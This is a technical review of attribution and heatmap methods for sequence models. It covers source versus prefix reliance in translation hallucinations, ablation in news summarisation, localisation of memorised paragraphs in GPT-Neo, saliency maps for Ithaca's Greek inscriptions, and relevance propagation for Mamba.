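*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) used a different measure, ALTI+, and found the opposite result on the source share. In each layer, ALTI+ compares the vector each token contributes with the layer's output vector, and gives a larger share to tokens whose vectors are closer to the output. It then multiplies the shares along all paths through the network. ALTI+ stops before the softmax over the vocabulary, so it cannot explain why the model outputs one word rather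 than another. When Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations in a German-English model by adding an unknown-word token to the prefix, the source contribution fell.

Xu and colleagues' result may differ from Voita and colleagues' because the researchers disturbed different inputs. The source share fell when they disturbed the prefix and rose slightly when they disturbed the source. Xu and colleagues instead suggest that the results differ because real model output differs from random prefixes. That explanation may be weaker, since Ferrando and colleagues' hallucinations were also real model output. The three studies also differ in languages and measures, so a direct test would disturb each input separately in the same model. In any case, a normal source share does not rule out a hallucination.

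### Training objectives, training data and stages of training

During ordinary training, the prefix is always a human translation, whereas in use it is the model's own and may contain errors. This mismatch is known as exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich had suggested in 2020 that it makes models rely too much on the prefix, but they did not measure that reliance. Voita and colleagues did, by comparing an ordinary model with three alternatives:

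- **Minimum risk training** samples 50 translations from the model for each source sentence, adds the reference translation, and shifts probability towards candidates that overlap more with the reference. The model therefore learns from its own output.
- **Word dropout on the target side** replaces 10 per cent of the prefix tokens with random ones during training.
- **Word dropout on the source side** does the same to the source tokens.

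With random prefixes, minimum risk training gave the highest source share and the most concentrated source contributions. Target-side dropout also raised the source share, while source-side dropout lowered it. With the models' own prefixes, minimum risk training and target-side dropout again raised the share, and source-side dropout made no noticeable difference.

These results also test the measure. A model trained with many corrupted prefix tokens should learn to rely less on the prefix, and the shares moved in that direction. The evidence for a link to hallucinations is less direct. Wang and Sennrich had already found that minimum risk training reduces hallucinations, but Voita and colleagues did not count them in their own models.

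Models trained on more data generally relied more on the source (a higher source share) and concentrated on fewer source tokens (lower entropy). Ferrando and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single multilingual model. Its source contribution was much lower when it translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, which have fewer than a million sentence pairs of training data, than into French or Spanish, which have over 100 million. From Zulu or Xhosa into English, the contribution was about the same as for French and Spanish. The shortage of data therefore seems to matter mainly when the prefix is in the low-resource language.

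Tourni and Wijaya (2023), in *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, report the reverse for English-French, where models trained on little data had a high source contribution. They also used relevance propagation, but their models started from pre-trained language models, and some also learned from machine-made translations of single-language text. Their English-French model reached a BLEU score of 31.1 with 22,000 sentence pairs, against 41.8 with 23 million. Voita and colleagues' finding may therefore hold only for models trained from scratch.

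Voita and colleagues also followed the shares through training. With a million sentence pairs, training took about 57,000 batches and went through three stages:

1. The source share fell, and the contributions of both source and prefix became more concentrated. Most of the change took place here.
2. All three trends reversed. The source share rose, and the model learned to use broader context.
3. The source share and the entropy of the prefix contributions reversed again, while the entropy of the source contributions kept rising. All the changes were small.

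After about 20,000 batches, the distribution of relevance was close to its final state. Models trained on more data, such as 20 million pairs, went through a fourth, slower stage in which both entropies fell again. Tourni and Wijaya confirm that the changes do not run in one direction, and that the source share in their English-French and English-Kazakh models fell at the beginning of training. A share measured early in training can therefore differ from that of the finished model.

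### Removing the article before drawing a map

Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, first asked whether a model that summarises news articles would have written the same word without the article. They studied BART, a pre-trained encoder-decoder Transformer, and compared predictions in three settings: the full summarisation model with the article, the same model without the article, and the original BART language model, which was not trained to summarise, also without the article. All three received the summary written so far.

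The following table shows four tokens from one summary, which begins with "David Cameron has urged Londoners to vote for the Conservatives in the mayoral election" and later mentions "Labour's Sadiq Khan".

| Next token | Probability from the language model without the article | Probability from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| "Khan" | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| "for" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "mayoral" | 0.01 | 0.56 |
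| "Cameron" | 0.01 | 0.99 |

After "Sadiq", the language model predicts "Khan" without any help from the article. It needs the article for "Cameron" and "mayoral".

Xu and Durrett sorted predictions on a larger scale by adding up the absolute differences between two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The sum is 0 for identical predictions and 2 for predictions with no overlap. On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, both models without the article came within 0.5 of the full model in 17.6 per cent of cases. In 69.6 per cent, both differed from it by more than 0.5, so the prediction depended on the article.

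In a few cases, only one of the models without the article matched the prediction of the full model, which could be a sign of memorised text. The original language model completed "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie" with "Jenner" at a probability of 0.99, while the summarisation model without the article gave "Minogue" a higher probability. Xu and Durrett suspected that the language model had seen some of the test articles during pre-training. They found 4.5 per cent of the test examples from CNN/DM, another news collection, in a public web corpus of the kind used to train such models.

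After this sorting, Xu and Durrett computed attributions only for the predictions that depended on the article. They tested each attribution method by showing the model only the highest-ranked tokens or sentences, and by masking or removing them. Integrated gradients did best overall, with gradient × input close behind. Occlusion, which masks one token at a time, did worse than other methods when many tokens were missing.

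Their examples show why they used both kinds of test, since a single number per token cannot distinguish a word that is sufficient from one that is necessary. Showing only the word "minister" from the article raised the probability of "Cameron" from 0.01 to 0.90, but masking "minister" in the full article left it at 0.99, presumably because other words provided the same information. For "Sadiq", by contrast, masking one occurrence of "Khan" lowered the probability from 0.97 to 0.38, but showing "Khan" alone left it at 0.01.

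Some predictions depend on several parts of the article at once. In 16.7 per cent of cases on CNN/DM and 6.0 per cent on XSum, a pair of sentences raised the probability by at least 0.5 more than any single sentence did.

Xu and Durrett recommend attributing over the source alone, because recent prefix words are always relevant and obscure the rest of the map. Voita and colleagues' method needs both the source and the prefix, since it measures each one's share of the total. The ablation is more convincing evidence of whether a particular word depended on the source, because it shows what happens when the input changes. Relevance shares are more useful for comparing averages across models or stages of training. Xu and Durrett acknowledge that the ablation can miss a dependence on the source, since the full model may still be taking "Khan" from the article even if the prefix is enough to predict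 it.

### Attention weights as a rival map

Cross-attention weights form a grid of output tokens against source tokens. Each row adds up to 1 across the source tokens alone, so the weights don't show how much the model relies on its own prefix. They also don't show how much information each source token supplies, even though they look like shares.

Ferrando and colleagues found that their model often gave the end-of-sentence token large attention weights, although the token contributed almost nothing to the layer's output. The more weight it received, the more of the output came from the prefix. They conclude that the model attends to this token to skip the source. When they compared source-target links with human annotations, the error rate was 47.7 per cent for raw attention weights and 38.8 per cent for their measure.

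With relevance propagation, by contrast, Voita and colleagues found that the source's end-of-sentence token influenced the translation more than any other source position. In normal translations of 30-token sentences, Xu and colleagues found that this token received 11.2 per cent of the source relevance, compared with 3.3 per cent if relevance were shared equally. This may be because relevance propagation also credits tokens, through the softmax step, for their effect on the attention weights. If so, a token that directs attention away from the rest of the source would receive relevance without supplying any content.

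Attention and relevance maps can also give opposite results for hallucinations. Xu and colleagues measured how static the source pattern was from one output token to the next, and compared hallucinated translations with normal ones. For hallucinations that got stuck in repetition, both maps were more static than normal, by 1.92 standard deviations for attention and 3.16 for relevance. For fluent hallucinations, which are the hardest to spot, the relevance map was again more static, by 2.16, but the attention map was less static, by 1.10.

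*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compares cross-attention with a perturbation map in models that transcribe or translate speech and have 125 million to 878 million weights. The map is made by masking random regions of the sound spectrum 20,000 times and measuring how much the prediction changes. In the two larger models, cross-attention averaged over heads and layers had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.63 with the map. Individual heads usually had lower correlations, and the first layer of the smallest model had a correlation of only 0.11.

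The encoder mixes information between positions before the decoder attends to them, which could explain part of the mismatch. Papi and colleagues therefore made a second reference map by masking the encoder's output instead of the sound. The correlation rose to between 0.52 and 0.75, so mixing explains only part of the mismatch.

Squaring the correlation between two maps gives the proportion of variance they share, which is only 24 to 40 per cent for the input maps. Papi and colleagues describe these results as attention capturing about half of the input relevance, but a correlation of 0.5 does not mean that attention accounts for half of that relevance.

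Papi and colleagues' deletion test is easier to interpret. They removed the time frames that each map ranked highest and measured how much the transcription deteriorated, on a scale where higher scores are better. Attention scored 41.2 and the full perturbation map scored 91.3. Much of this gap comes from detail about sound frequencies, which attention cannot represent. When they reduced the perturbation map to attention's time resolution, it scored 52.9.

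Attention weights are far faster to produce, however. For the smallest model, generating the transcripts and attention weights for the test set took about two and a half minutes, while the perturbation maps took about 27 hours. Papi and colleagues did not test gradient maps, which need only one backward pass per output token. Their study shows that attention is an incomplete guide, but not whether gradients would be better for speech. Xu and Durrett tested both attention and gradient-based methods on text, and the gradient-based methods performed better.

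## Transformers that recite memorised paragraphs or restore damaged text

Language models sometimes reproduce a paragraph of their training data word for word. The prefix only triggers the recitation, and the content has to come from the model's weights, whereas a translation model can take its content from the source sentence. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) looked for the prefix tokens that trigger a recitation and the weights involved in it.

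The study used GPT-Neo 125M, a decoder-only Transformer with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. Each head computes its own attention weights. The model was trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text and code that is public, so anyone can check the model's output against it.

Stoehr and colleagues took 13,450 paragraphs of exactly 100 tokens from the Pile. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and let it continue with the most probable token at every step. Their main measure, exact match, is the number of generated tokens that agree with the original before the first mismatch. The memorised set contains the 442 paragraphs for which all 50 tokens agreed. The comparison set contains 12,422 paragraphs with an exact match of 10 or less.

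The paper's examples of memorised paragraphs are boilerplate, such as a newsletter sign-up form, a trademark notice and web page code. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) treats memorised sequences that occur more than five times in the training data separately from rarer ones. Stoehr and colleagues do not, so their findings may not hold for a passage the model saw only a few times.

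### Replacing prefix tokens one at a time

To find the triggers, Stoehr and colleagues replaced each of the 50 prefix tokens, one at a time, with a random token from the vocabulary, had the model generate a new continuation, and recorded how far the exact match fell. The map has a single row because each cell shows the effect on the whole continuation instead of on one output token.

In the newsletter form, replacing one occurrence of "email" lowered the exact match by 45 tokens, so the recitation went wrong after five, even though the word is about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix. In other memorised paragraphs, a few distinctive tokens could also change the continuation, sometimes from early in the prefix. Most of the new continuations were still grammatical and meaningful.

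Most single replacements did much less damage. In 50 memorised paragraphs, replacing one token shortened the exact match by 12.2 tokens on average across all positions, and by more near the end of the prefix. In 50 non-memorised paragraphs, the average drop was 33.1 tokens. The second figure must measure the match with the model's own original continuation, since its continuations of these paragraphs matched the training text for at most 10 tokens.

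Stoehr and colleagues conclude that memorised continuations are harder to corrupt than non-memorised ones, but part of the difference may come from the measure. If the model gives the most likely token a probability of 0.31 and the next most likely 0.30, a slight disturbance can swap them, and the measure counts every token after the swap as lost. In a memorised paragraph the most likely token usually has a large lead, so the same disturbance doesn't change the output. The averages for the two groups therefore reflect the size of this lead as well as how much the model depended on each token.

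A small drop also doesn't prove that a token plays no part. Several tokens may each be enough to identify the paragraph, so the model can do without any one of them, as Xu and Durrett found with news summaries. Replacing tokens in pairs or groups would reveal such substitutes, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and a 50-token prefix already has 1,225 pairs.

### Gradients with respect to weights

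Stoehr and colleagues also computed gradients, but mainly with respect to the model's weights rather than its input. These gradients produce a different kind of map. Suppose a layer multiplies the vector xₜ at every position t by the same weight matrix W, giving yₜ = W xₜ. If L is the loss and δₜ is its derivative with respect to yₜ, the two gradients are

∂L/∂W = Σₜ δₜ xₜᵀ

∂L/∂xₜ = Wᵀ δₜ

The weight gradient sums over all positions, so it can show which parts of the network matter for a paragraph but not which tokens matter. The input gradient keeps a separate vector for each position, so it can be drawn over the text.

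The loss here is the negative log-likelihood of the last 50 tokens, averaged over those tokens. Stoehr and colleagues studied 50 weight matrices in each layer of GPT-Neo 125M, four for each of the 12 heads and two in the block that transforms each position separately. For each matrix, they took the largest absolute gradient of any single weight and averaged it over 50 paragraphs. The resulting map is a grid of 12 layers by 50 matrices.

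The gradients were larger overall for non-memorised paragraphs because of the choice of loss. For a token with probability p, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p. This is 0.7 when p is 0.3, but only 0.01 when p is 0.99, a typical value in fluent recitation. A heatmap over the prefix of a perfectly memorised paragraph could therefore look almost blank if its target score were the log-probability instead of the logit.

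Stoehr and colleagues report that memorised paragraphs have more gradient in the lower layers, while non-memorised paragraphs have more in the higher layers. In one figure caption, however, they write that memorised paragraphs have lower absolute gradients in the lower layers. The most likely explanation is that memorised paragraphs have smaller gradients in total, but a greater share of them in the lower layers.

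Stoehr and colleagues tested whether the map identifies useful weights by trying to make the model forget memorised paragraphs. They took ten training steps that raised the loss on these paragraphs while penalising any change in the model's predictions for other paragraphs. In a second experiment, which they call editing, they trained the model to produce an altered continuation instead. The table shows the average exact match after training. For the other paragraphs, the match is measured against the model's original continuation. Without training, all values would be 50.

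| Weights updated | Forgetting: memorised | Forgetting: other | Editing: memorised | Editing: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.90 | 45.11 | 25.65 | 37.57 |
| 0.1% with the largest gradients | 26.75 | 45.84 | 33.65 | 38.67 |
| Random 0.1% | 49.80 | 44.86 | 49.80 | 44.86 |

In the forgetting experiment, updating only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients disrupted recitation as much as updating all of them. In the editing experiment, it was less disruptive than updating all the weights but far more disruptive than updating random ones. The comparison with random weights is somewhat unfair because a large gradient means, by definition, that a small change to the weight has a large effect on the loss. The results show that changing the high-gradient weights easily disrupts recitation, but not that the paragraph is stored only in those weights. Even the best result left more than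 half of the 50 tokens intact on average.

### An attention head for rare tokens

The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (counting from 0) stood out most in the weight map. This matrix determines what information the head passes on from each position it attends to. It also stood out when Stoehr and colleagues repeated the map with the training objective from the forgetting experiment, but that is weak confirmation. The penalty for changing other predictions has a gradient of zero until the weights start to change, so before then the new objective has the same gradient as the old loss with its sign reversed.

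They then took gradients with respect to the information each head passes on from each prefix token. This comes closest to a gradient heatmap over the text, but it starts inside the network instead of at the embeddings, and by layer 1, attention in layer 0 may already have mixed in information from earlier tokens. For the newsletter form, head 2 had large gradients at "Subscribe" and "Washington" but not at neighbouring tokens such as "." and "of". The token "email", which had the largest effect in the replacement test, also stood out.

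The attention weights showed a similar pattern. Stoehr and colleagues ranked the 50 prefix tokens of each paragraph from rarest to most common in their collection and added up the attention each head gave to each rank across 1,000 paragraphs. For head 2, attention correlated with frequency at −0.97. They suggest that the model may compute a signature of each paragraph from its rare words and use it to look up the rest.

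This remains a hypothesis. The frequency test included paragraphs that were not memorised, so the head appears to attend to rare tokens in any text. Rare tokens also help with ordinary prediction, since they reveal more about the topic than a common word like "of" does. Stoehr and colleagues also identified other components when they used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes.

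Later work also complicates the emphasis on lower layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises an experiment by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, who reduced verbatim recall by switching off attention in the highest layers while preserving the model's general performance. It also describes a study by Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that certain token sequences in the prefix acted as triggers. The lower-layer vectors at these triggers encoded influential tokens of the continuation, and the model filled in the rest through ordinary language modelling. If so, only some of the recited tokens come directly from memory, and the heatmap for a token the model filled in could look very different from the heatmap for a memorised one.

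### The opening of a passage as a trigger

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) varied which part of a memorised passage served as the prefix. They trained Llama-style models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. Most of the data came from educational web pages, and 2 per cent came from public-domain books. The book excerpts included groups of 500, and the models saw every excerpt in a group the same number of times, from 1 to 128 depending on the group. Each excerpt filled the models' whole context window of 8,192 tokens.

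The models recalled excerpts best by far when the prefix came from the beginning of the window. Given only the first 50 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens perfectly for 248 of the excerpts it had seen 128 times. Recall dropped sharply when the prefix began further into the excerpt. Lengthening a later prefix helped, but never made up for the missing opening. When the prefix started at the beginning, making it longer reduced recall in the two smaller models.

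This result is compatible with the replacement test, in which later prefix tokens had more effect on average, because the interventions differ. Stoehr and colleagues changed one token and kept the rest in position, whereas Xu and colleagues removed the whole opening and moved the remaining text to positions it had not occupied in training. Changing a single early token can have little effect even if recitation depends on the opening as a whole.

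A bright first column in a heatmap could reflect either the attention sink at the first token or a real dependence on the opening words. Xu and colleagues partly separated the two by retraining the smallest model with attention to the document-start marker blocked. Recall from the opening hardly changed, so the text itself was enough to trigger recall.

How strongly recall depends on the opening can also vary with training. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of language models, describes training with Goldfish Loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the loss so that the model never learns a passage as one unbroken sequence. After this training, recall of the most strongly memorised 5 per cent of sequences did not show the sharp decline that Xu and colleagues had found.

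None of these studies of openings uses gradients, and all of them examine text that follows its prefix. A model trained to fill gaps can also use the text after the gap. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) tested recall of a memorised middle section with 100 tokens of context divided between the two sides. The model attended to both sides, but slightly more to the text before the gap, and recall improved steadily as more of the 100 tokens came from before the gap. The model still wrote the missing section from left to right, which explains why it needed preceding text to start from.

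### Maps for damaged Greek inscriptions

*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) describes Ithaca, a Transformer trained to restore missing letters in ancient Greek inscriptions, identify the region an inscription came from and estimate its date. Ithaca also uses the text on both sides of a gap, but it doesn't have to fill the gap from left to right. It first fills in the letter it predicts with the highest probability, then repeats the process with that letter in place.

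A heatmap for a restored letter therefore has columns for the text on both sides of the gap, whereas a map for a model that reads only earlier tokens has an empty triangle. When the gap has several letters, the rows follow the order in which they are restored. If Ithaca restores the third letter before the first, the row for the first can show influence from the third. Date and place need only one row each, because the model predicts each of them once for the whole inscription.

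Assael and colleagues published maps for all three tasks. The restoration map is for a decree of 360/1 BC about an alliance between Athens and the Thessalians, and it highlights "Athenians" and "Thessalians" at each step in restoring the word "alliance". The dating map highlights the name Nikias and the word for "generals" in an Athenian inscription that Ithaca dated to 413 BC. Historians date it to 414–413 BC and connect it with the expedition to Sicily, in which Nikias was a leading figure. The map for place highlights words typical of documents that freed slaves at Delphi.

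Schoinaki (2025), in *Improvements to the explanations of Ithaca's chronological attributions of ancient Greek inscriptions*, gives the formula for the maps. Ithaca represents every position by two embeddings, one for the character and one for the word it belongs to. The attribution at position i is

Sᵢ = clip(‖gᵢᶜ ⊙ xᵢᶜ‖ + ‖gᵢʷ ⊙ xᵢʷ‖, 0, 1)

where x is an embedding, g is the derivative of the predicted class's logit with respect to it, and the superscripts stand for character and word. The clip function replaces any value above 1 with 1.

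Schoinaki calls this gradient × input, although that name usually refers to a dot product. If two embedding entries contribute 2 and −2, they cancel in the dot product, giving 0. Their norm is about 2.8, which is clipped to 1, the brightest possible value. Readers therefore cannot tell from an Ithaca map whether a highlighted word is evidence for or against a prediction, and the word's net contribution may be zero.

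There is little evidence that the maps are faithful. For place attribution, Assael and colleagues compared a map with a list of words that often occur in correctly attributed inscriptions, and found several of the same words in both. This makes the map plausible, but a word can be common in Delphic texts without being the one the model used. Assael and colleagues also found that historians restored 72 per cent of gaps correctly with Ithaca's help, against 25 per cent without it. That experiment didn't test the maps, because the help consisted of a ranked list of 20 suggested restorations.

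Schoinaki says the original maps are often noisy, highlighting many characters or words at once. The thesis compares them with integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and other methods by checking how highly each ranks personal names that point to a narrow range of dates. This again tests plausibility, since Ithaca could date an inscription correctly from a legal formula instead of a name. The comparison covers only dating and leaves restoration to future work. A direct test for the alliance decree would be to replace "Thessalians" with another word and see whether "alliance" remains the top suggestion.

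Aeneas, a related model for Latin inscriptions, can also restore gaps of unknown length and uses photographs to identify where an inscription came from. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) mentions saliency maps showing which parts of the input influenced its predictions, but doesn't specify the tasks or the formula. In the accompanying study, 23 historians worked with similar inscriptions retrieved by Aeneas, with or without its predictions, so the results don't isolate any benefit from the maps. Google DeepMind also announced that Aeneas would power an upgraded Ithaca, so the maps published in 2022 may not describe the current version.

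## How far back Mamba and Llama models draw on their input

A Transformer stores vectors for every token in its context, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) returned to a recurrent design with a fixed-size state. They argue that a recurrent model is limited by how well it compresses the context, and that earlier models of this kind did poorly on text because they could not select what to store.

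A heatmap can show whether tokens thousands of positions back still affect Mamba's predictions, but standard gradient maps are unreliable for this architecture. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) therefore adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba and used it to compare how far back a Mamba model and two Llama models draw on their input.

### A state with input-dependent updates

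The central component of Mamba is a selective state space model. At each token t it updates a state h and computes an output y:

hₜ = Āₜ hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input at token t. Āₜ sets how much of the old state remains, B̄ₜ sets how much of the new input enters, and Cₜ determines what the layer reads out of the state. Earlier state space models used the same values for these three parameters at every step, whereas Mamba computes them from the input, which makes it selective.

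The input controls Āₜ through a step size Δₜ, with Āₜ = exp(ΔₜA), where A is a learned matrix that stays the same for all tokens. If the state is a single number, with A = −1 and B = 1, Gu and Dao's formulas reduce to Āₜ = e^(−Δₜ) and B̄ₜ = 1 − e^(−Δₜ). A step size of 0.1 then keeps about 90 per cent of the old state and takes in 10 per cent of the new input, while a step size of 3 keeps about 5 per cent and takes in 95 per cent. In this case the update has the same form as a GRU's, so Mamba can pass over a filler word with a small step and overwrite the state at an important word with a large one.

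Applying the first equation repeatedly expresses the output at position n as a sum over all earlier inputs:

yₙ = Σₖ Cₙ Āₙ … Āₖ₊₁ B̄ₖ xₖ

Each input's contribution shrinks as it is multiplied by every later value of Ā. In the one-number example, a step size of 0.1 at every token would leave 0.005 per cent of an input after 100 tokens, and a step size of 0.001 would leave 90 per cent. The REAT method of Du and colleagues splits a recurrent network's logit in the same way, but it must approximate the retention factor for an LSTM. In Mamba, Āₜ is exactly that factor, although the sum covers only one layer of the network.

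Gu and Dao report that Mamba solved two artificial tasks, copying selected tokens and recalling what had followed an earlier token, on sequences of more than a million tokens. How quickly a state forgets also depends on the matrix A. *Generalization Error Analysis for Selective State-Space Models Through the Lens of Attention* examines how A's spectral abscissa, the largest real part of its eigenvalues, affects training stability and generalisation across sequence lengths. The spectral abscissa is −1 in the one-number example, and a value closer to 0 would make the state forget more slowly.

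### Three places where the total changes

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues started with gradient × input and checked, layer by layer, whether the total attribution stayed the same. They found that it changes in three components specific to Mamba.

One is the SiLU activation function, y = x · σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. If R(y) is the relevance of the output and f is the target score, gradient × input gives the input a relevance of

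R(x) = R(y) + ∂f/∂y · σ′(x) · x²

The second term is a surplus that arises because x appears twice in the function and the derivative accounts for both appearances. For example, if the target score is y and x = −2, the output is −0.24, but gradient × input gives 0.18, which has the wrong sign as well as the wrong size.

The state update has a similar problem. A small change to a token alters both what enters the state and how much of the old state survives, and the derivative combines the two effects. To see this in the one-number example, let the step size simply equal the input:

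hₜ = e^(−x) hₜ₋₁ + (1 − e^(−x)) x

With an old state of 4 and an input of 1, the new state is 1.47 + 0.63 = 2.10. Gradient × input assigns 1.47 to the old state and −0.47 to the input. These attributions add up to 1.00 instead of 2.10.

The third component is a multiplicative gate. Each Mamba block multiplies the output of its state space model, z_A, by a gate, z_B, which it computes from the same input. If z_A = 2 and z_B = 3, the product is 6. The derivative is 3 with respect to z_A and 2 with respect to z_B, so multiplying each factor by its derivative gives both a score of 6. The scores total 12, twice the output. Each score correctly measures how much the product would fall if that factor alone became zero, but the two cannot both be shares of the same 6. Two gates in a row would quadruple the total, and ten would multiply it by 1,024, unless other parts of the network offset the increase.

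### Holding factors constant in the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues restore the total by treating certain factors as constants when they compute derivatives. This doesn't change the forward pass, and therefore doesn't change the model's prediction.

- **SiLU:** They hold σ(x) constant, which makes y a fixed multiple of x. In the example, the input receives −0.24, the same as the output.
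- **State update:** They hold Āₜ, B̄ₜ and Cₜ constant. The old state receives 1.47 and the input 0.63, which add up to 2.10.
- **Gate:** They hold half of the product constant, writing it as y = ½ · z_A z_B + ½ · [z_A z_B], where the brackets mark the constant part. Each factor receives 3, and the total is 6.

Running gradient × input on the modified network then produces the MambaLRP map. On the 130-million-weight model, this took 0.031 seconds per text, compared with 0.034 seconds for ordinary gradient × input and almost a second each for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which both averaged 30 gradients.

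Holding only the gate z_B constant would also conserve the total, but it scored lower in the perturbation test described below (1.58 against 1.98 for film-review sentiment). Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not try holding z_A constant instead, because that would cut off the state space model, which carries information over long distances.

These rules extend the approach of *XAI for Transformers*, which holds the attention weights and the normalising factor constant, whereas *AttnLRP* (2024) lets relevance pass through the softmax. Attention weights depend on the vectors they multiply, much as Mamba's parameters depend on its input. For centred inputs, the resulting change in the total depends on the covariance between the vectors and the scores from which the attention head computes its weights. In layer normalisation, the fraction of relevance that survives gradient × input is

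1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x])

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only 0.001 per cent remains. MambaLRP therefore also holds the normalising factor constant in Mamba's own normalisation layers.

Treating factors as constants has a drawback, as the state-update example shows. Setting the input to 0 would leave the state at 4 instead of 2.10, because nothing would erase the old value, so the token lowers the state. Gradient × input has the right sign, at −0.47, while the conserving rule assigns the token 0.63. This rule gives a token no credit for making Mamba keep or discard older text. A MambaLRP map could thus highlight a distant date without highlighting the nearby word that made the model read that date out of its state.

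### Faithfulness on classification tasks

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used a perturbation test to check whether conservation improves the maps in practice. They fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion weights on four text classification tasks. They then disrupted each text's tokens step by step, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and recorded the logit of the predicted class. The score is the area under the curve for the least-relevant-first order minus the area for the most-relevant-first order. A score near 0 means the ranking is no better than chance. A negative score means the tokens at the bottom of the ranking mattered more than those at the top.

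Two of the rival methods treat Mamba as if it had attention. They can do this because, in the sum over earlier inputs, the product in front of each xₖ acts like an attention weight. Attention Rollout combines these weights across layers, and MambaAttr combines them with gradients. The table shows the results for SST-2, the sentiment task, and Medical BIOS, where the model predicts a person's medical occupation from a short biography.

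| Method | SST-2, 130M | SST-2, 2.8B | Medical BIOS, 130M | Medical BIOS, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Gradient × input | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.20 | −1.43 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.38 | −0.68 | 1.66 | −1.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.32 | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.66 | 0.45 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| MambaAttr | 1.19 | 0.34 | 3.13 | 5.33 |
| Relevance propagation, normalisation fixed only | 0.88 | 0.82 | 2.22 | 5.31 |
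| MambaLRP | 1.98 | 1.16 | 3.91 | 7.08 |

MambaLRP scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and task, while gradient × input scored below zero in nine. Gradient × input did much better in recent Transformers, where Liu and colleagues found that it identified important tokens far better than random selection. However, the two tests differ in more than architecture, since Liu and colleagues measured next-token prediction.

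SmoothGrad did well on all four tasks with the smallest model but scored below zero on all four with both larger models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same noise level for every model size, so choosing a level for each model might have worked better.

They also conclude that attention-based maps outperformed purely gradient-based ones. MambaAttr's results support this, since it scored higher than integrated gradients in 11 of the 12 combinations. However, MambaAttr also uses gradients. Attention Rollout, which uses no gradients, scored higher than integrated gradients in only six combinations.

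Much of MambaLRP's advantage over gradient × input comes from how it handles normalisation layers, which are not specific to Mamba. For the largest model on Medical BIOS, fixing normalisation alone raised the score from −1.43 to 5.31, and adding the three Mamba-specific rules raised it to 7.08. For the smallest model on SST-2, though, the three rules contributed more than half of the improvement.

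Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also removed each of the three rules in turn, testing the smallest model on SST-2 and a version of Mamba for images on ImageNet, a collection of photographs.

| Rules in use | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.94 | 4.62 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| Without the state-update rule | 0.58 | 0.14 |

The paper describes all three rules as essential, but dropping the SiLU rule lowers the score by only about 2 per cent. Dropping the gate rule has a moderate effect, perhaps because doubling the relevance of every token in a layer doesn't change how the tokens rank. Dropping the state-update rule has by far the largest effect.

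The rules also interact, so applying only some of them can make a map worse. On SST-2, correcting the SiLU and the gate but not the state update gives 0.58, while correcting none of the three gives 0.88. Some of the errors in the uncorrected network must have offset one another.

### Distances in 127 long texts

To compare how far back the models draw on their input, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset often used to test how models handle long contexts. They prompted the pre-trained 130-million-weight Mamba model to summarise each text and had it generate ten tokens. For each generated token, they selected the ten most relevant earlier tokens and recorded how many positions back each one was. This gives 12,700 distances per model.

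Most of the relevant tokens were near the end of the input, but some were spread throughout the context. In one text of 5,775 tokens, the model completed a sentence about an album with its release year, 1972, and the heatmap highlighted dates mentioned much earlier. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues see this as demonstrating the long-range ability that others had only assumed Mamba had.

In an appendix, they repeated the experiment with Llama-2 and Llama-3, using the propagation rules from *XAI for Transformers*. The last column of the table shows how each model began its summary of a text of about 8,000 tokens.

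| Model | Weights | Distances to the most relevant tokens | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | Spread most evenly over the whole context | One Cyrillic letter, repeated |
| Llama-3 | 8 billion | Mostly short, with more from the middle distance than for Mamba | "The mall is anchored by Hudson's Bay, Walmart" |
| Mamba | 130 million | Mostly short, with some from the whole context | "The mall is located in the heart of the city" |

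Llama-2's most relevant tokens were the farthest back, but they were mostly line breaks and the marker that opens a text, whereas those for Llama-3 and Mamba included meaningful words. The marker is always at the beginning, so each time it ranks among the ten most relevant tokens, it adds a distance almost as long as the text. Attention sinks can produce this pattern in a Transformer even if it doesn't use what the early text says. Llama-2 was also trained on sequences of only up to 4,096 tokens, and its output broke down on longer texts. For a text of about 4,000 tokens, it wrote "Ohio" over and over.

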